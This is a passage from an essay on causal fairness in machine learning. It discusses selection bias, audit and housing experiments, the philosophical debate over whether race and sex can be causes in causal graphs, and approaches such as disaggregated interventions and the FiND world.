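Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this condition rarely holds. In a randomized trial, treatment is assigned by chance, so the treated group shows how the untreated group would have fared with it. Most causal fairness models treat sex or race as if it were also randomly assigned. In the law school data, that means the men who applied would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and looked just like the women who applied if they had been born female. This is implausible for the 1950s, when many such men would never have reached college if they had been born female.

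The mistake can hurt the people the correction is meant to help. Suppose sex has no effect on test scores, and that in a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each sex would score 160 and half 150. All the men apply to law school, but the women who would score 150 are discouraged from applying. The male applicants then average 155 and the female applicants 160. A model that treats sex like a randomized treatment estimates that being female adds 5 points. Correcting for this supposed advantage takes 5 points off every woman's score, so a woman who scored 160 ranks below a man with the same score.

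The condition can hold in a selected dataset only if selection favours the same kinds of people in the same proportions whatever their sex. Fawkes and colleagues regard birth sex in a whole population as close to random, but think the assumption is much less reasonable for race, even in a whole population. In the doctoral thesis *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, which includes both papers, Fawkes (2025) concludes that selection affects almost every application of fair machine learning and makes most causal effects impossible to determine from observational data alone.

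### Experiments on the contested arrows

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…*, a blog post signed Jessica, recounts a talk in which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that causal methods in machine learning need assumptions that researchers can't back up with observational data. Social scientists have studied some of the contested arrows more directly, by changing the supposed cause themselves or by finding cases where chance or a court changed it.

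The arrow from group to decision has the best evidence. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.7 per cent of the résumés with distinctively white names and 6.5 per cent of those with distinctively black names. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a similar experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found a smaller gap of about 2 percentage points. Both studies assigned the names at random, so hidden differences between applicants cannot explain the gaps.

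These experiments are strong evidence of direct discrimination in the first stage of hiring. They don't help in choosing between the infra-marginal and intersectional views, because direct discrimination is wrong under both. That choice depends on the arrow from race to the rest of the résumé. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose criticism the blog post discusses, objects that the experiments leave out this influence by holding everything else on the résumé fixed.

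The first premise of the argument for parity, that unfair conditions lower measured merit, concerns this arrow. In the 1990s, the American government's Moving to Opportunity experiment offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in very poor neighbourhoods. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found in 2016 that children who were under 13 when their families used a voucher to move to a less poor area earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties, or roughly $3,500 a year. Children who were older when they moved gained nothing. Also in 2016, Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico used court-ordered reforms that raised school spending in some districts to estimate its effect on wages. They estimated that 10 per cent more spending throughout a child's schooling led to about 7 per cent higher wages, with larger effects for poor children.

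This is good evidence that childhood conditions affect what people achieve. It fits the premise imperfectly, though, because an earlier follow-up of Moving to Opportunity found no clear improvement in children's test scores. An admissions office that used those scores might have missed the benefit. The lottery also compared poor families with other poor families. It therefore shows that the arrow exists, but not how much of the gap between two racial groups it explains, and the argument for parity requires it to explain the whole gap.

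The psychological research Foulds and colleagues cite is weaker. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported in 1995 that black students did worse on a difficult verbal test when the researchers presented it as a measure of ability, an effect they called stereotype threat. In 2018, Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts tested the corresponding claim about girls and mathematics in a preregistered study of 2,064 Dutch secondary school students and found no overall effect. Their study doesn't directly test the original claim about race, but it is large and makes stereotype threat a poor explanation for a wide gap in test scores.

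The evidence that poverty reduces mental capacity is mixed. Anandi Mani and colleagues found in 2013 that Indian sugarcane farmers did better on cognitive tests after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang later randomly assigned low-income Americans to take tests shortly before or after payday, and found no difference in cognitive performance. A few days short of cash may be too mild to show the effects of long-term poverty, so this result is stronger evidence against a quick effect than against a slow one.

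The first premise would hold even if both psychological effects were negligible, since a school without advanced courses can lower its students' scores without affecting their attention. The premise that potential is equal across groups is harder to test, because no experiment measures potential. The neighbourhood results support it only indirectly, in that the more of a gap conditions explain, the less is left for a difference in potential to explain.

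## Whether race and sex can be causes in a graph

The résumé experiments changed names and the housing lottery changed neighbourhoods, but neither changed anyone's race. Fairness researchers nevertheless draw graphs with arrows running out of a protected attribute, which treats race or sex as separate from its effects. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this separation is a mistake. If they are right, better evidence will not settle which graph is correct, because all of them contain the same error.

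### "Had this person been white"

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Saying that a drug cured a patient implies something about what would have happened without it, and a trial can test this by giving the drug to some patients and not to others. Nobody can assign people a race this way, so on Holland's view race is not a cause.

Researchers' practical inability to manipulate race or sex in an experiment matters less than it seems. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet everyone understands what that experiment would involve. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson also defend the idea that belonging to a demographic category can have effects, in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*. Their tests for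 interactions between race and gender depend on this idea.

A harder problem is that "had this person been white" could describe several experiments. Suppose the employer with a pass mark of 10.5 has black applicants who average 10 and white applicants who average 12, and a black applicant scores 9.2. With a white-sounding name on the form, the applicant would still score 9.2 and be rejected. Had the applicant been white from birth, they might have scored 11.2 and got the job. If unfair conditions explain half of the gap, the applicant would have scored 10.2 in a fairer society and just missed the mark. Weinberger adds that a person who had lived their whole life as a member of another race might never have applied for this job. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by stating which change they mean, but they then have to justify using that change to test for discrimination.

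Courts face the same difficulty. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer fired a gay man. In 2020 a majority of the US Supreme Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed.

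### The modularity objection

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann writes that the argument over manipulation "has proceeded on the wrong terms". The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a black comedian, disguises himself as a white man, which shows that at least one kind of manipulation is fairly easy. Her objection is about what race and sex are. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection in four steps.

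1. A causal graph assumes modularity: each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so one can change it while the others stay as they were.
2. This is possible only if the variables are distinct things, each of which would still be what it is without the others.
3. Sex, as a social category, consists partly of the patterns that the graphs show as its effects, such as who applies to which department.
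4. Changing those patterns therefore changes what sex is, and nobody can assume that its other effects would stay the same.

To find the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley, an analyst changes the applicant's sex in the model and holds the department fixed. This requires that sex and department can vary separately.

The second step rests on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. Throwing a rock can cause a window to break, and the throw comes before the break. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but don't cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this distinction to religion. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the Pope's infallibility. If these arrows were separate mechanisms, every Catholic could start attending synagogue on Saturdays without changing what "Catholic" means or its other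 effects. That is absurd, because those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which an example about earlobes supports. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but not the kind of wrong people mean by sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no wider significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would begin to look like discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that such social patterns are part of the categories the law protects.

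The example shows that the pattern helps explain why the rejection is wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern is part of the category. Someone could hold that sex is a bodily trait and that discrimination against women is serious because of the consequences society attaches to that trait. On that view, sex is distinct from its effects, and the second step raises no problem.

### Department choice

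Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call mathematics a "male-y thing" because more men than women apply to study it and people associate it with men. Suppose a mathematics department gets 160 applications from men and 40 from equally good women. It admits 40 per cent of the men but only 25 per cent of the women, because its members picture a mathematician as a man. An analyst who treats the arrows in the graph as separate will estimate the direct effect of sex at 15 percentage points, and will predict that if 100 men and 100 women applied, the department would admit 25 of the women. But if half the applicants were women, the members might well picture mathematicians differently and admit 40 of them. The direct effect of sex on admission would then depend on the effect of sex on who applies, which the analyst had treated as separate.

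A defender of graphs can accept this and add an arrow from the share of women among this year's applicants to the committee's attitudes next year. Modularity may hold in the larger graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that the pattern of applications is part of what it means to be a woman in this society, and that no causal arrow can represent that.

Their answer applies to the general pattern, not to each applicant. A woman who applies to study mathematics is no less a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow for this in their religious example, where Clara is a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. Someone investigating the Berkeley committees wants to know what they would have done with a particular application if it had said "male". Changing one form doesn't change the general pattern, so the objection has little force against that inquiry. It is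 much stronger against any method that changes an arrow for everybody, as both the infra-marginal and the intersectional ideal worlds do.

### Signals of race

Weinberger's reply to the objection starts from the résumé experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey. They left out some names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are more common among black Americans but that respondents did not perceive as black. Leaving them out makes sense only if the names matter as signals of race. The researchers set the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been white, while the imaginary applicant stays black. Weinberger calls this signal manipulation.

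Weinberger's proposal differs from an earlier one by Greiner and Rubin, who replaced race with the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer's perception can explain a rejection, but it can't explain why the applicant went to a worse school years before. Weinberger therefore keeps both race and its signals in the graph. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a nearly identical forgery, purely because of a social convention. A researcher can test this only by changing the label, but authenticity is still distinct from the label. In the same way, race can be a status that society creates and still be distinct from the names and faces by which people recognize it.

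Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if everything that varies with race counts as a signal of it, including a person's university, wealth and social standing. Race itself would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé and colleagues also cite evidence that a name can change how employers read other details on a résumé, such as the university or home town. This second worry seems less serious for the résumé experiments. An employer who thinks less of a degree after seeing a black-sounding name is treating the applicant worse because of race, and the gap in callbacks includes that reaction.

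Weinberger accepts that his method does not work in some cases. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because audiences read a smile differently on a man. A fairer test might have the actor smile less, and then perhaps speak or stand differently too. Weinberger thinks that once the list of things to change has no end, the question about causes no longer has a clear meaning.

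His reply therefore defends the arrow from race to a particular decision, but not the arrow from race to measured merit, on which the infra-marginal and intersectional views differ. Teachers and landlords also respond to signals of race, but testing their combined influence would require changing every signal throughout a childhood, and those signals can't all be listed either.

### Race as a description at a higher level

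Mossé and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that race consists partly of social facts, but still treat it as a cause. In their example, a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson card both because the card is crimson and because it is red. The two explanations don't compete, since crimson is a way of being red. A graph with "crimson" and "red" as separate variables would violate modularity, because nobody can change a card from red to blue and leave it crimson. The solution is to draw two graphs, one for shades and one for colours, and state which shades count as which colour.

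Similarly, one graph can contain race, and another can contain the features that make it up, such as ancestry, appearance, name and social position. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of those features to put the person in another category. Mossé and colleagues call the higher-level graph causally consistent if every way of making the same change has the same effect. The graph for the bird is causally consistent because the bird ignores blue cards of every shade.

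Race may not be consistent enough to serve as a single cause across different settings. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal lowers the callback rate from 10 to 7 per cent, and that changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically black university, lowers it from 10 to 5 per cent. The effect of race is then 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on which feature the researcher changes, and a researcher who averages the two must justify the weights. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race is consistent enough, and regard this as largely an empirical question.

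Their proposal answers the objection that graphs and social categories are incompatible, but it helps less with fairness criteria that treat causal paths differently. If department choice is part of what sex is, it belongs in the lower-level graph, next to the word "female" on the form. An analyst could still measure the effect of each, but the effect of department choice would then be the effect of one part of sex, not an indirect effect that a university can set aside. The university would have to explain why that part may count against an applicant.

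### Changing conditions within each group

Another response is to leave race and sex out of the graph. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) uses social categories only to divide people into groups. The arrows run from something a decision-maker can change to an outcome, and researchers estimate the effect separately for each group.

In one of their examples, an employer gets fewer applications from one gender and can set up booths at career fairs. Suppose 120 men and 60 women apply now, and the employer can afford one booth.

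| Booth | Men who apply | Women who apply | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Fair 1 | 150 | 90 | 240 | 60 |
| Fair 2 | 130 | 100 | 230 | 30 |

An employer who wants the most applicants will choose fair 1, and one who wants to narrow the gap will choose fair 2, and neither needs to know what a woman would have done if she had been a man.

The method avoids the dispute about what sex is, but it assumes from the start that the gap is unfair. Bynum and colleagues say that the employer knows that men and women want to apply at about the same rate, so the problem is access, not interest. This claim resembles the premise of equal potential in the argument for parity, and the method can't test it. They also acknowledge that a graph may contain at most one feature that helps to define the category, so someone still has to decide which features do. With two such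 features, changing one could change the other by definition, and the arrows would again be unclear.

### A fictitious world chosen on moral grounds

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) treat the role of the protected attribute as a moral decision. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. People are never equal in every respect, so a society has to decide which differences matter for a given purpose. Bothmann and colleagues reduce this decision to three questions: what makes a person worthy of the treatment, how the treatment should depend on that worthiness, and which attributes are protected.

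Calling an attribute protected means deciding that individuals should not bear its consequences. If ethnicity affects a defendant's risk of reoffending through schooling or policing, society may choose to take responsibility for that effect. Judges should then use the risk the defendant would have in what Bothmann and colleagues call the fictitious, normatively desired (FiND) world, where protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Unlike counterfactual fairness, which changes a person's group within the same causal graph, this approach removes the arrows and leaves the group unchanged.

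Nobody has data from that world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. They move each non-white defendant to the same rank among comparable white defendants. In the COMPAS data, warping reduces a 63-year-old non-white man's record from 23 prior offences to 15, and his predicted risk falls from 83 to 30 per cent. On average, predicted risk fell by 9.2 percentage points for non-white defendants and by 0.5 for white defendants.

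Judges should be concerned that the predicted risk of a white woman of 50 with 30 prior offences fell from 94 to 53 per cent, although the method changed no white defendant's record. Her prediction fell because the altered records of non-white defendants led the model to give prior offences less weight. Bothmann and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration. The method involves a further moral choice, because moving white defendants to the non-white ranks would equalize the groups just as well but raise the predictions for white defendants.

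Researchers can stipulate which effects should not count without knowing what those effects are. Bothmann and colleagues say that their approach will be useful only if researchers can remove some causal relations without modifying others, which again requires modularity. They allow that other relations, such as the one between income and reoffending, might differ in the FiND world. This fits Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that a society in which race had no effects would differ in many other ways, but it makes the FiND world harder to estimate from records of the actual world.

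### Which criteria survive

Suppose the modularity objection is correct. The criteria then fare differently, depending on what they require of race or sex.

| Criterion | What it requires | If the objection is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration, differential fairness | A record of each person's group | Auditors can still measure it |
| Conditional parity | The same, and a variable that counts as legitimate | Auditors can still measure it, but the variable may be part of the category |
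| One risk threshold for everyone | An estimate of each person's risk | Unaffected |
| Counterfactual fairness | Something about a person that stays the same when the group changes | Little may be left to stay the same |
| Path-specific fairness, no unresolved discrimination | Separate paths out of the protected attribute | Fails for any path through a part of the category |

The criteria at the top of the table can still be used as measurements, but an analyst can no longer choose between them with Chiappa and Isaac's rule, which needs the paths from the protected attribute to be separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace the causal graph with a diagram of what makes up the category, followed by a moral argument about which of those parts a decision may act on. They have not shown how to turn such a diagram into a test that an auditor could run. They do not reject testing, but they argue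 in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024) that any test of discrimination needs a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

The objection also affects the two ideal worlds differently. The infra-marginal ideal world removes one arrow out of group and keeps another, which is possible only if the two arrows are separate. The intersectional ideal world removes the disadvantage itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that this changes what the group is, and they think antidiscrimination efforts should aim at such a change.

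Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child called Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or whether they would if society had different norms about childhood. For race, the first question is about what they call attribute discrimination, and the second is about norm discrimination. Potential, as Foulds and colleagues define it, belongs with the second, because it does not require imagining a person as a member of another race.

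The housing lottery is more useful than the résumé experiments for judging the intersectional view because its results do not depend on whether race is a cause. It still falls short of what norm discrimination requires, because moving some families to better neighbourhoods does not change the rest of society or whatever it attaches to race.
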